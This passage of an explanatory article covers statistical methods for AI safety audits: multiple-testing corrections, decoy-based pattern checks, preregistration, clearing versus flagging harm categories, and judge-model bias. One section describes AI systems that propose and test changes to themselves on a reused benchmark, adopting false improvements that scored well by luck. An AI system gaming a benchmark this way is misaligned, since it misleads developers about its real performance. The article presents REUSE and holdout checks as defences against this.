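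The caliper test might transfer better, with a promised limit instead of the significance threshold. AI developers rarely select results by p-value, but a company that promises to keep failures below 5% has a reason to prefer reporting 4.8% over 5.2%. A surplus of reported rates just below such limits would be suspicious. The test needs many results and a published limit for each. More reports would include these if developers followed STREAM.

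### Patterns found by searching through failures

An evaluator can also select results without hiding any. After a test, a person or program can search the failures for patterns, such as more errors on long documents. With enough candidate patterns, some will look convincing by chance. If a language model reads the failures and proposes explanations, nobody knows how many alternatives it passed over, so there is no number of tests to use in a Bonferroni correction.

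Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, developed a procedure called JANUS that checks proposed patterns against decoys, which are patterns with no real connection to the failures. The steps are:

1. The auditor lists yes-or-no properties of the test questions, such as whether the question is long, and fixes the list before looking at the errors.
2. The auditor splits the questions into a discovery set and a holdout set.
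3. On the discovery set, the software calculates a gap for each property: the error rate on questions that have it minus the rate on those that don't.
4. The software makes each decoy by picking a property at random and shuffling its yes-or-no labels among the questions. It then calculates the decoy's gap in the same way.
5. It chooses the lowest threshold at which the estimated share of false patterns is at most 10%.
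6. It measures the selected properties again on the holdout set. It reports a property only if the gap has the same direction and is at least ten percentage points.

The estimate in the fifth step is

estimated false share = (*L* / *K*) × *D* / max(*R*, 1)

where *L* is the number of properties, *K* is the number of decoys, and *D* and *R* are the numbers of decoys and properties whose gaps reach the threshold. Tench and colleagues' false cluster discovery rate for brain maps uses almost the same ratio, with randomised peaks in place of shuffled labels.

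Repantis and colleagues first tried JANUS on a task with a known difficulty. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find a code in a document full of tables, and some of the 160 questions required a longer chain of lookups. The model failed on 65% of those questions and 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed six of ten properties. Five of the six involved long chains, so they amount to one finding. The sixth was a lower error rate when the relevant rows came late in the tables.

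JANUS confirmed nothing on samples from two public benchmarks. In the same data, SliceLine, a program that searches for groups of questions with high error rates, found such groups, including one with a 93% error rate. In a separate analysis of one benchmark, 20 of 34 properties had a discovery gap of at least ten points. Only one of the 20 exceeded 95% of the decoys, and its gap shrank from 36 points on the discovery set to 5 on the holdout set. An auditor who had looked only at the discovery set could have reported that property as a serious weakness.

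The decoys themselves added little. BH at 10%, followed by the same holdout check, confirmed the same six properties in the first task and none in the other two. JANUS also produced more false reports. Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors 50,000 times, so that no pattern was real, and counted how often each method confirmed at least one:

| Data set | BH | JANUS |
|---|---|---|
| Table lookups (10 properties, 200 decoys) | 1.4% | 3.3% |
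| MuSiQue (7 properties, 100 decoys) | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| LongBench v2 (41 properties, 100 decoys) | 1.4% | 8.5% |

JANUS does worst on LongBench v2 because it has only 100 decoys for 41 properties. If none of the properties matters, the largest of the 141 gaps has about a 29% chance (41 in 141) of belonging to a real property instead of a decoy. When it does, no decoy has a gap that large, so the estimated false share is zero and the property passes the discovery stage. In the simulation, at least one property passed that stage 23% of the time. With 1,000 decoys, that figure fell to 10%, and false confirmations fell from 8.4% to 3.7%.

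The holdout check was more valuable because it removed well over half of the false discoveries under both methods. It also lets the auditor count the tests. If a language model proposes ten explanations after reading one set of failures, and the auditor tests those ten on fresh questions, the auditor has to correct for ten tests, however many other ideas the model generated.

Splitting the data reduces statistical power. In simulations with the same sample sizes, JANUS confirmed a real gap of 15 points less than 10% of the time. It reached an 80% confirmation rate only for gaps of about 36 points or more, or about 46 points in the LongBench v2 configuration. The null results on the two public benchmarks therefore don't rule out moderate weaknesses.

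### Benchmarks that developers use again and again

A holdout set protects against selection only while nobody has used it to make decisions. Developers often test a model on a benchmark, change the model and retest it on the same benchmark. Automated systems can repeat this cycle hundreds of times.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes how false improvements arise when an AI system repeatedly proposes changes to itself and tests them on the same benchmark. Picking the best of several candidate changes favours those that scored well by luck, and testing over many rounds makes such lucky scores more likely. Ordinary corrections can handle both problems by accounting for the number of tests. But after the first round, earlier benchmark results also influence which changes the system proposes next, which violates an ordinary test's assumption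 that the candidate is independent of the test questions. Neuroscientists call a similar mistake circular analysis, or double dipping, in which a researcher uses the same data to select a brain region and to measure its effect.

Sun and colleagues' procedure, REUSE, limits what the system can learn from the benchmark:

1. In each round, the system proposes up to *K* changes to the current model, using separate development data.
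2. REUSE tests the current model and each changed version on the same benchmark and looks only at the questions where one succeeds and the other fails. If a change makes no difference, each version should win about half of these.
3. If at least one change passes a strict significance threshold, REUSE adopts the passing change with the largest improvement.
4. The system learns which change REUSE adopted, if any, and nothing else. It never sees scores or individual answers.

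Because only the decisions come back, the benchmark can influence later proposals only through the history of decisions, and the possible histories can be counted. Before round *t*, with *r* changes already adopted, there are

*H* = C(*t* − 1, *r*) × *K*ʳ

possible histories. C(*t* − 1, *r*) is the number of ways to choose the rounds in which REUSE adopted a change, and *K*ʳ covers which change it adopted each time. REUSE divides its 5% error allowance among all the comparisons that could arise. Each comparison receives

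0.05 × 1/[*t*(*t* + 1)] × 1/[(*r* + 1)(*r* + 2)] / (*H* × *K*)

The two middle fractions divide the allowance across rounds and across numbers of adopted changes, and each set of fractions sums to at most one. So the chance of ever adopting a change that isn't a real improvement is at most 5%, by Boole's inequality.

The threshold soon becomes extremely small. With eight candidates per round, there are 2,304 possible histories by round ten if REUSE has adopted two changes. If half the allowance goes to the significance test and the rest to estimating the size of the improvement, the threshold is about 0.000000001. But the required evidence grows much more slowly than the threshold shrinks. Suppose the two versions disagree on 200 of 2,000 questions. The new version would need to win 123 of the 200 in the first round and 143 in round ten, compared with 113 for an ordinary one-sided test at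 0.05.

Sun and colleagues tested the procedure on a system that improves a program for classifying types of forest cover. A language model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds. The researchers judged each adopted change on 50,000 separate examples and called it false if it brought no improvement there. With a benchmark of 2,000 examples, 30 runs of each method gave these results:

| Rule for adopting a change | Changes adopted per run | False ones in 30 runs | Final improvement (points) |
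|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Elite (keeps a population of versions) | 14.3 | 89 | 6.72 |
| Uncorrected test at 0.05 | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Bonferroni | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

Under the Elite rule, about 21% of the adopted changes were false. Most of the benefit came from requiring any significance test, since an uncorrected test at 0.05 cut the number of false changes to four. Bonferroni had none, so the experiment doesn't show that counting histories prevents errors that Bonferroni would allow. REUSE produced a larger improvement than Bonferroni, probably in part because its threshold is much more lenient in the first few rounds. With a benchmark of 10,000 examples, that advantage almost disappeared, with improvements of 7.19 points for REUSE and 6.90 for Bonferroni.

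False changes also did little damage here. Adopting the best score each time led to 75 false changes, but the final improvement was as large as with REUSE, and the benchmark overstated it by only 0.4 points. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that reusing benchmarks has often caused less overfitting in practice than worst-case theory predicts. A false change to a safety system could matter more, for example if a developer removed an older safeguard because its replacement scored slightly better.

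Nobody has yet shown that REUSE works for safety testing, which Sun and colleagues mention only as a possible extension. The limit on feedback would be the hardest requirement to meet. Developers normally read the harmful answers so that they can fix the cause, but reading answers from the benchmark would break the guarantee. They would need one set of prompts to learn from and another that returns only decisions. The second set would also have to stay out of the model's training data, which is difficult for a public benchmark.

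### Registering an evaluation in advance

Ioannidis recommended registering protocols to prevent selective reporting in brain research, and some AI researchers now recommend it for their own field. Researchers who preregister a study publish their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before they collect data, so readers can compare the plan with the final report. Preregistration is still rare in AI evaluation. Reuel and colleagues' records included a field for a preregistration link, and it was empty for every benchmark.

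Vaccaro (2026) argues in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that such experiments need preregistration even more than experiments on people do. Researchers can vary the model, the wording of the prompt, the temperature, the rule for repeating failed runs and how software interprets the answers. Another run takes seconds and costs pennies, so they can try many combinations and publish only one.

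To show how much a result can depend on the choice of model, prompt, question and analysis, Vaccaro measured anchoring across 2,430 combinations of the four. Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number that the person or model has just seen. Some combinations showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented their agreement as a robust finding.

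In a registration template, Vaccaro asks researchers for the exact model version, the full text of the prompts, all settings, the rules for excluding answers and, if a judge model scores the answers, that model's version and prompt. Vaccaro also asks how many prompts and models they tried in pilot tests. If they plan to check whether a result holds for other models, they must list those models in advance and report the results for all of them.

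Vaccaro cites an objection from economists who use language models as simulated people. They argue that registration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because a researcher could run the whole study, find a result and then register it. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes an undisclosed search easier and so increases the need for a public commitment. But this doesn't solve the problem, because researchers could lie on the template about whether data collection has begun and about their pilot tests.

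Publishing the code does not prevent selective reporting. Anyone can rerun the code to confirm the published result, but they can't learn from it which other versions the researchers tried and discarded. The developer with 40 categories could publish reproducible code for only the 20 that improved.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a form of registration that doesn't depend on honesty about earlier runs. Researchers develop their procedure on existing models, then register it with a rule for which future models are eligible. They run the final study on the first eligible model released afterwards. Nobody outside the company that builds that model can tune the procedure to it in advance.

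Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two questions with known answers. In one, language models classified 100 peer reviews from 2020 as AI-written or not, and the researchers assumed that none were. In the other, models compared food diaries from two consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories, which was the second day about half the time. The team tried 11 configurations of prompts and settings on 20 models. They recorded a false effect if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

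For the reviews, 23 combinations of model and configuration produced a false effect, and 17 of those effects disappeared on the next model. For the diaries, 32 of 44 disappeared. Thomas and colleagues also registered their own experiment before the release of Grok 4.20. Seven configurations had produced a false effect on the previous model, and six of them did not produce one on Grok 4.20. The team also created a real effect by resampling the diaries, and it was about as likely to reappear on the next model as in a repeat test on the same model.

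These success rates should be compared with the rate of false effects across all valid combinations. For the diaries, 44 of 184 valid combinations (24%) showed a false effect in the published results. A configuration picked at random would therefore fail on the next model about 76% of the time, close to the 73% that Thomas and colleagues observed for the selected ones. Registration thus removed nearly all the advantage of searching for a favourable configuration for the diaries, as intended. For the reviews, 26% of the false effects carried over, while 12% of all valid combinations showed a false effect, so some of the advantage may have survived.

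The test itself still has an error rate, and the thresholds here were lenient. A model guessing at random on 100 pairs of diaries would choose the second day at least 53 times in 31% of tests. Thomas and colleagues calculate that a one-sided test at 0.05 would require 59%. Only two of the 184 combinations reached that level, and both fell below it on the next model, although one still met the 53% threshold. The experiment therefore mostly concerns shifts too small to be significant. Researchers would still need to combine registration with a proper test and a correction for the number of planned comparisons.

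Researchers could try to get round the protocol by registering the configuration with the strongest false effect so far, but at least 60% of such effects still disappeared. They could also register many configurations privately and publish only the one that worked. Some registries discourage this by blocking near-duplicate plans or by making every plan public after a delay. Waiting for a newer model without registering would not be enough, because four of the six models released after the team's own registration still gave a false effect with at least one configuration.

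For someone who registered on a random day during the study, the median wait for the next eligible model was only about ten days. The protocol suits research on language models in general, where one recent model can stand in for another. But a safety audit usually concerns one particular model, and results from another company's next release can't replace results from that model.

A developer could register the audit of its next model before training ends. The registration would list every harm category, so readers could tell that a report on only 20 of 40 was incomplete. But the developer could still keep training the model until it passed the registered prompts. To prevent that, an outside evaluator could keep the prompts secret, publish a digital fingerprint that proves they haven't changed, and decide in advance which version of the model to test.

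## Finding a hazard and showing there is none

Even when a developer registers an audit in advance and reports every category, readers still need to know what each result can establish. Flagging a category (declaring that it has a problem) and clearing it (declaring that its failure rate stays within a stated limit) are separate claims that need separate tests.

### Two null hypotheses

A significance test can only give evidence against its null hypothesis, so the auditor has to make the null hypothesis the opposite of the claim. Suppose the limit is a failure rate of 1%:

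| Aim | Null hypothesis | False positive | Missed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging | The rate is 1% or lower | A false alarm | An undetected hazard |
| Clearing | The rate is 1% or higher | A hazard declared safe | A safe category left uncleared |

The argument for borrowing corrections from brain research depends on false positives being the more serious error. That is doubtful when an auditor is flagging hazards, but much more plausible when the auditor is ruling them out, because a false positive then means declaring a real hazard safe.

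An audit that doesn't flag a category hasn't shown that the category is safe. Suppose a model fails on 3 of 100 prompts. If its true failure rate were 1%, three or more failures would occur about 8% of the time, so the result isn't significant and the auditor can't flag the category. But the auditor can't clear it either, because the 95% upper limit on the true rate is 7.6%. This limit is the highest true rate at which three or fewer failures would still occur at least 5% of the time.

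Treating "not flagged" as "safe" would also reward small tests. A model with a true failure rate of 5% would go unflagged about 74% of the time with 20 prompts per category, but almost never with 500. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) similarly warns drug developers in *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) that a trial can fail to reject a null hypothesis simply because it had too few participants.

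The mistake still occurs in new research on fairness audits, which check whether an algorithm treats groups of people differently. In *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) test whether the disparity is zero in every group and issue a "certificate of fairness" if the test isn't significant. They applied the method to COMPAS, a US program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Among defendants rated high risk, the share who reoffended was higher for African-American than for white defendants. The 95% interval for the difference was 1.8 to 5.8 percentage points, which excludes zero, so COMPAS would not get a certificate. With a quarter as many defendants and the same observed difference, the interval would run from about −0.2 to 7.8 points, which includes zero. The method would then certify COMPAS as fair because there was less evidence.

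### Non-inferiority and equivalence tests

An auditor who wants to show that a new version of a model is no worse than the old one needs a non-inferiority test:

1. Before seeing the results, choose a margin δ, the smallest rise in the failure rate that would be unacceptable.
2. Take as the null hypothesis that the rate has risen by δ or more.
3. Calculate the one-sided 95% upper limit on the rise, which is the observed difference plus 1.645 standard errors.
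4. Declare the new version non-inferior if this limit is below δ.

An equivalence test rules out large changes in both directions. It consists of two one-sided tests, one against a rise of δ or more and one against a fall of δ or more, and the auditor declares equivalence only if both are significant at 5%. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and δ.

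Suppose the old and new versions each fail on 10 of 500 prompts. The observed difference is zero, but its standard error is 0.89 points, so the upper confidence limit on the increase in failure rate is about 1.5 points. The new version is non-inferior with a margin of two points but not with a margin of one. If both true rates are 2%, the auditor would need about 2,400 prompts per version for an 80% chance of passing with the one-point margin. The auditor would need fewer if the two versions respond similarly to the same prompts and the analysis pairs their answers.

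The choice of margin can decide the result. Even a two-point rise, from 2% to 4%, would double the number of harmful answers.

### Flagging one hazard among 50 categories

Suppose an auditor compares two versions of a model in 50 harm categories, with 500 prompts per version in each. The failure rate has risen from 2% to 5% in one category and hasn't changed in the other 49. If the two sets of answers are independent, the difference in the affected category has a standard error of

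SE = √(0.02 × 0.98/500 + 0.05 × 0.95/500) = 0.0116

The true rise is therefore 0.03/0.0116, or 2.59 standard errors. An uncorrected two-sided test at 0.05 requires an observed difference of 1.96 standard errors, so the chance of detecting the rise is P(*Z* > 1.96 − 2.59), or about 74%. The Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/50 = 0.001 requires 3.29 standard errors, which lowers the chance of detection to about 24%. At that threshold, the observed rise would have to be about 3.8 points, more than the true rise of three, so the auditor would detect the hazard only if sampling error made the rise look larger than it is.

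Without a correction, each unchanged category has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm in the harmful direction, so the auditor should expect about 1.2 false alarms (49 × 0.025), compared with 0.02 under Bonferroni. BH would improve little on Bonferroni here because only one effect is real.

The auditor can do better by using a lenient screen and then a strict retest:

1. Select every category in which the new version does worse with a one-sided p-value below 0.10.
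2. Retest only those categories, using fresh prompts.
3. Divide a one-sided error allowance of 0.025 by the number of categories retested, and flag those whose new p-values are below the result.

The screen flags the real hazard about 90% of the time and also flags about five unchanged categories. With six categories to retest, the Bonferroni threshold in the harmful direction is 0.025/6, or 0.0042, compared with 0.0005 for all 50 categories.

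| Procedure | Chance of detecting the rise | Expected false alarms | Average prompts per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 74% | 1.2 | 25,000 |
| Bonferroni | 24% | 0.02 | 25,000 |
| Screen, then retest with 1,000 prompts per category | 77% | Under 0.03 | 30,800 |
| Screen, then retest with 2,000 prompts per category | 90% | Under 0.03 | 36,600 |

The advantage comes mainly from the screen, which lets the auditor use the extra prompts on the few categories that might have a problem. If the auditor instead spread 36,600 prompts evenly over the 50 categories and applied Bonferroni once, the chance of detection would be only about 44%.

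The retest has to use fresh prompts for the same reason that JANUS needs a holdout set. The auditor then has to correct only for the categories retested. Categories that the screen doesn't select for retesting remain unflagged, but the screen hasn't shown that they are safe.

### Clearing 20 categories

Now suppose that a model answers 300 prompts in each of 20 categories without a single failure. If the true failure rate in a category is *p*, the chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%:

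*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

The upper limit is therefore about 1.0% for each category. If the auditor wants 95% confidence that all 20 limits hold, the Bonferroni correction sets the error rate for each at 0.05/20, or 0.0025, and each limit rises to about 2.0%.

These limits assume independent prompts. If the 300 prompts were 30 basic requests, each phrased in ten ways, with a correlation of 0.3 as in the earlier example of related prompts, the limit for a single category would be roughly 3.6%.

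An auditor who makes only one claim, that every category is below 1%, doesn't need to correct for the number of categories. Berger (1980) explained why in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, using the example of a buyer who needs upholstery fabric to meet standards for strength, colourfastness and fire resistance. The buyer tests each property at the 5% level and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test.

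Suppose the claim is false, so at least one category has a true rate of 1% or more. The auditor will make the claim only if every category passes its test, and that category has at most a 5% chance of passing. The chance of a false claim is therefore at most 5%, however the tests depend on each other. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test because the null hypothesis is a union (at least one category is at or above the limit) and rejecting it requires an intersection (every category passes).

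The risk of a false claim of safety is greatest when one category is exactly at the limit and the others are almost perfectly safe. Only that category's test is then likely to fail, so the chance of error is close to the full 5%. If several categories are over the limit, all of them have to pass by luck, so a false claim is usually less likely.

The same data can support, without contradiction, a limit of 1.0% for every category and a limit of 2.0% when all limits must hold together. The auditor can always use the highest of the 20 individual limits as a 95% limit for the worst category, because it is at least as high as that category's own limit. The auditor needs the stricter correction to state a separate limit for each category, such as 1% for fraud and 4% for self-harm, and be confident in all of them together.

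If some of the 20 categories fail and the auditor wants to publish a list of those that passed, the auditor also needs a correction. If every category has a true failure rate of exactly 1%, each has a 4.9% chance of passing with no failures in 300 prompts. The chance that at least one passes is then about 63% if the tests are independent. The intersection-union test protects against a false claim about the whole set, but not against false claims in a list of whichever categories happened to pass.

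The main drawback is that a very safe model will often fail. A model with a true rate of 0.1% in every category, a tenth of the limit, has a 74% chance of no failures in 300 prompts. Its chance of passing all 20 categories is 0.74²⁰, or about 0.25%. With more prompts, the auditor can allow a few failures per category and still keep the chance of a false claim below 5%:

| Prompts per category | Failures allowed | Chance that a model with a rate of 0.1% passes all 20 |
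|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0.25% |
| 473 | 1 | 18% |
| 628 | 2 | 59% |
| 773 | 3 | 85% |
| 913 | 4 | 95% |

Tripling the number of prompts raises the chance of passing from almost zero to 95%. The auditor has to choose a row before the test begins, because adding prompts after the first failure would give an unsafe model further chances to pass.

The FDA takes the same approach when a drug has to succeed on several measures at once. It requires no correction, because the trial can succeed in only one way, but it warns that requiring success on every measure reduces power. If two independent measures each have 80% power, the chance of success on both is only 64%. With 20 such measures, it would be about 1%.

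Some people have suggested loosening the threshold for each measure to 0.06 or 0.07 to make up for this. The FDA rejects the idea because it would weaken the evidence on each measure. In a safety audit that tested each category at 0.07, a model with one bad category and many good ones could have as much as a 7% chance of being declared safe.

### Fairness audits that separate the two tasks

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, developed separate methods for flagging groups and for clearing, or "certifying", them. They consider a false certificate worse than a false flag, so they control the FWER for certificates and the FDR for flags.

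To certify groups, their software repeatedly resamples the data and records the largest scaled error in any group, much as max-T records the largest test statistic. The distribution of these errors determines how far above or below the limit a group's result must be for the group to be certified. The guarantee holds only in large samples. In one simulation with a target of 10%, the chance of at least one false certificate was 17% with 400 observations and 9.5% with 1,600. Power also depends heavily on sample size. In another simulation, the share of groups meeting the standard that the method certified rose from 14.5% with 100 observations to 71% with 1,600.

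Cherian and Candès use BH to flag groups. They applied it at 10% to the COMPAS scores of 6,781 defendants, grouped by race, sex and age. They looked for groups whose false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk, was more than five points above average. BH flagged nearly every group under the age of 25.

A defendant can belong to several groups at once, just as a prompt can count towards several harm categories. Cherian and Candès proved that BH controls the FDR in large samples even when groups overlap, if each outcome is yes-or-no and the comparison rate is known in advance. An AI audit with pass-or-fail scores and a fixed limit could meet both conditions. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* also uses BH to flag groups, and calls the FDR the false flagging rate, but its proof covers only groups that don't overlap.

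Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, use "certification" in nearly the opposite sense. Their "violation certification" establishes that a group's disparity exceeds a tolerance, so it is a strict form of flagging. Their "sensitivity screening" is a lenient form that accepts more false alarms in order to miss fewer violations, and neither method establishes that a group's disparity is within the tolerance.

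They compared the two approaches in simulated audits of 26 groups, with about 38 people in each. Half of the groups exceeded the tolerance by a quarter of a standard deviation, and the researchers applied BH at 5%:

| Method | Violating groups flagged | Average share of flags that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Violation certification | 18.5% | 4.4% |
| Most sensitive screening method | 57.7% | 15.5% |

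The screening method found three times as many violations as certification, but the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure no longer kept the false flagging rate at 5%. When every group was exactly at the tolerance, so any flag was false, screening flagged at least one group in 90% of audits, compared with 5% for certification.

One part of the screening statistic compares two random halves of the same group, so it carries no information about how the group differs from the comparison rate. Tang and colleagues include it to stop the method from becoming too conservative. Because of this part, a single screening test at 5% flags about one in 20 groups that are well within the tolerance, however large the sample. With enough data, an ordinary one-sided test would almost never flag those groups. The simulations don't compare screening with the simplest alternative, which is to run the strict test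 with a higher target for false flags.

In the COMPAS data, Tang and colleagues found with 90% confidence that the racial difference in reoffending among defendants rated high risk is at least 2.51 points. This is a violation if the tolerance is one point. It isn't enough to certify a violation at a tolerance of three points, but it doesn't show that the difference is below three points either. The interval in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, from the same number of defendants, extends to 5.8 points.

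Tang and colleagues describe their bound of 2.51 points as a stronger certificate than the 1.87 points reported by Cherian and Candès. But their method assumes that the comparison rate, here the rate for white defendants, has negligible error, and they estimated that rate from the same data, so their bound is probably too high.

### Screening drugs for side effects

Drug trials involve both tasks too, since regulators want to know which of the many recorded side effects are real and which risks they can rule out. In its 1998 guidance on trial statistics, the FDA recommends p-values as one way to flag safety measurements that need more attention. It considers corrections for multiple tests appropriate, but says that missing a real effect is usually a greater concern than a false alarm. When researchers want to show that a drug causes no unacceptable harm, the agency prefers confidence intervals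 to significance tests, because wide intervals clearly show how little a trial reveals about rare events.

Other statisticians have worried more about false alarms. Mehrotra and Heyse (2004), in *Use of the false discovery rate for evaluating clinical safety data*, point out that researchers routinely calculate a p-value for every side effect in every body system. Without a correction, the many false positives can make a safe drug or vaccine look more dangerous than it is.

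Their solution, the double FDR method, uses the fact that related side effects often occur together. JMP, a maker of statistical software, explains that the method gives more weight to a side effect if related ones also differ between the treatments, and less weight if they don't. Methods of this kind typically work in two steps:

1. Choose a p-value to represent each body system, such as the smallest one in the system, and correct these across systems.
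2. Correct the p-values for individual side effects, and flag an effect only if both its own p-value and its system's pass.

*Statistical methods leveraging the hierarchical structure of adverse events for signal detection*, a 2024 review, describes seven methods based on corrected p-values. Five control the FDR and only one controls the FWER, which suggests that statisticians in this field generally accept some false alarms.

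An AI auditor could group narrow harm categories in the same way, such as by putting phishing, fake invoices and identity theft under fraud. A small rise in all three would then be more convincing than the same rise in three unrelated categories. But the method could miss an isolated hazard. If a model became much more likely to write phishing emails but no more likely to help with other kinds of fraud, the lack of related problems would count against the finding.

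Some drug-safety tables are structured much like AI audits. *Comparative Reporting Patterns of Rabeprazole and Other Proton Pump Inhibitors in EudraVigilance* (2026) compares reports of suspected side effects for rabeprazole, a stomach-acid drug, with reports for four similar drugs across 27 classes of side effect, for a total of 108 tests. The study applies BH to all 108 and uses Bonferroni as a stricter check. It also looks for differences that are significant and in the same direction against all four drugs. That requirement could miss a risk that rabeprazole shares with one of them.

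Trial designers can also treat expected and unexpected harms differently. In a webinar for drug developers, the FDA's industry training service (SBIA, 2024) distinguished between analyses of side effects that researchers already suspect, a general search for others, and follow-up analyses of anything surprising. An AI auditor could similarly run large, preregistered tests for known hazards and a lenient screen for everything else, then retest anything the screen finds.

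Regulators have sometimes also required evidence that a hazard is absent. Beasley describes a 2008 FDA rule that required developers of diabetes drugs to show that a new drug didn't raise the risk of serious heart problems too much. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio had to be below 1.3. Beasley notes that the drug often had to look better than the control to pass. With groups of equal size and an observed ratio of 1, a trial would need more than about 220 heart attacks, strokes and similar events to rule out a ratio of 1.3.

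For rarer harms, large enough trials may not be feasible. Beasley and Tamura argue that researchers have no robust evidence on whether drugs cause many rare and serious events, and that getting it would be practically impossible. AI auditors can test many more cases because running a prompt costs far less than enrolling a patient. Showing that a failure rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent prompts without a failure. An automated test can run that many, but it is much harder to write 30,000 prompts that represent what real users will ask.

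### The costs of each error

Auditors who favour lenient flagging argue that a missed harm is worse than a false alarm because it can reach every user of a model, while a false alarm leads to some extra testing. The FDA's concern about missed side effects and the case for sensitivity screening both support this view.

Critics of lenient flagging reply that each false alarm takes time to investigate, and that after dozens of them, a team may dismiss a real warning. A false public accusation can also harm a developer, as Tang and colleagues point out in their case for strict certification of violations.

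The disagreement depends partly on how common real hazards are. Suppose a missed hazard is *C* times as bad as a false alarm. In the example with 50 categories, dropping the Bonferroni correction adds about 1.2 false alarms and raises the chance of detecting a real hazard by 49 percentage points. If every audit contains one real hazard, dropping the correction is worthwhile when *C* is more than 1.2/0.49, or about 2.4. If only one audit in 20 does, *C* has to be more than about 50, which may still be too low a ratio for help with a serious crime but is probably too high for an occasional rude answer.

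False alarms are more likely to make a team ignore real warnings when the table is large. With 50 categories, the uncorrected test detects the hazard about three times as often as the Bonferroni-corrected test, so the corrected test would do better only if false alarms led the team to dismiss more than two-thirds of real warnings. That seems unlikely with about one false alarm per audit. A table of 5,000 cells would produce about 125 false alarms in the harmful direction, and a team might understandably ignore most of the warnings.

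Under Bonferroni, auditors can set different thresholds for different categories, as long as the thresholds add up to the total error allowance. If the auditor gives half of a 5% allowance to the most dangerous of 50 categories and divides the rest among the other 49, the chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 5% in the most dangerous category increases from 24% to 64%. The chance of detecting the same rise in each of the others falls only to 19%. The auditor has to choose the favoured category before seeing the results.

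Screening and retesting reduce the conflict further, because a computer can check most of the false leads before anyone investigates them. Retesting is easier for AI than for drugs, where it may require another trial. But it removes only the false alarms that come from chance, because a faulty judge model will probably make the same mistakes on the fresh prompts.

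## Measurement choices that shift many results at once

A faulty judge model makes systematic mistakes, which push results in the same direction every time, so fresh prompts can't correct them. Using more prompts reduces the chance error that comes from the particular prompts and answers in a test, but the systematic error stays the same size.

If a model's true failure rate is *p*, the test has *n* prompts and the systematic error is *b*, the expected squared error of the measured rate is approximately

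*b*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*

With a failure rate of 5% and a systematic error of one percentage point, chance error equals systematic error at about 500 prompts. With 20,000 prompts, chance error falls to about 0.15 points, so nearly all the remaining error is systematic.

### How a small judge error becomes a significant result

A judge model can miss unsafe answers or flag safe ones. If it catches a share *S* of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags a share *F* of the safe ones, then

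measured rate = *p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *F*

Suppose models A and B both fail on 5% of prompts. The judge catches every unsafe answer but also flags about 1% of A's safe answers, perhaps because A explains its refusals at length. A's measured rate is then 6% and B's is 5%. If this comparison is one of 40, Bonferroni's limit is 0.00125, which requires a difference of 3.23 standard errors:

| Prompts per model | Standard error of the difference | Chance of a "significant" difference |
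|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.44 points | 0.6% |
| 2,000 | 0.72 points | 3% |
| 5,000 | 0.46 points | 15% |
| 10,000 | 0.32 points | 45% |
| 20,000 | 0.23 points | 88% |

Bonferroni limits false positives that come from chance, so it doesn't remove a difference caused by the judge's mistake. A stricter threshold would only raise the number of prompts needed for the false difference to become significant. If the judge made the same mistake in all 40 comparisons, with 20,000 prompts per model in each, about 35 comparisons would be significant, all of them false positives.

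Using smaller categories only partly protects against this. A table of 40 categories with 500 prompts each also has 20,000 prompts per model. Almost no category would show a significant difference on its own, but the overall failure rates would still differ by about 4.4 standard errors.

Testing more prompts can also make a false claim of safety more likely. Suppose the true failure rate is 1.5%, the limit is 1%, and the judge misses half of the unsafe answers, so the measured rate is about 0.75%. An auditor who tests at the 5% level would wrongly clear the category about 11% of the time with 500 prompts and 98% of the time with 20,000.

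An error that affects all models equally largely cancels out when an auditor compares the models with each other, but not when the auditor compares each one with a fixed limit. An error specific to one model distorts both comparisons. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) describes a large error of this kind. Llama 4 Maverick often discusses several options before it answers a multiple-choice question. Its score on a test of social bias rose from 76.7% to 93.0% when the scoring software read the last option mentioned instead of an earlier one. The change made little difference to the other models.

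Many safety tests are also so small that chance error is a serious problem. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, calculate that if 75 of 150 prompts get unsafe answers, the 95% interval for the rate of unsafe answers runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. They call for larger data sets, but also list problems that more prompts wouldn't solve, such as ambiguous definitions of harm and judges that are biased for or against particular models.

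### The same questions under four conditions

Gringras's main study tested whether safety scores change when a model runs inside a scaffold, which is software that calls the model several times or gives it tools. Six models answered up to 2,617 questions directly and through three scaffolds:

- In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and simple tools such as a calculator.
- In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first answer, and the first copy can revise it once.
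- In map-reduce, the model splits the question into smaller ones, answers them separately and combines the answers.

The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social stereotypes, TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions, and a third tests for sycophancy. The fourth combines XSTest and OR-Bench, which test whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. After exclusions, the study had 60,112 scored answers.

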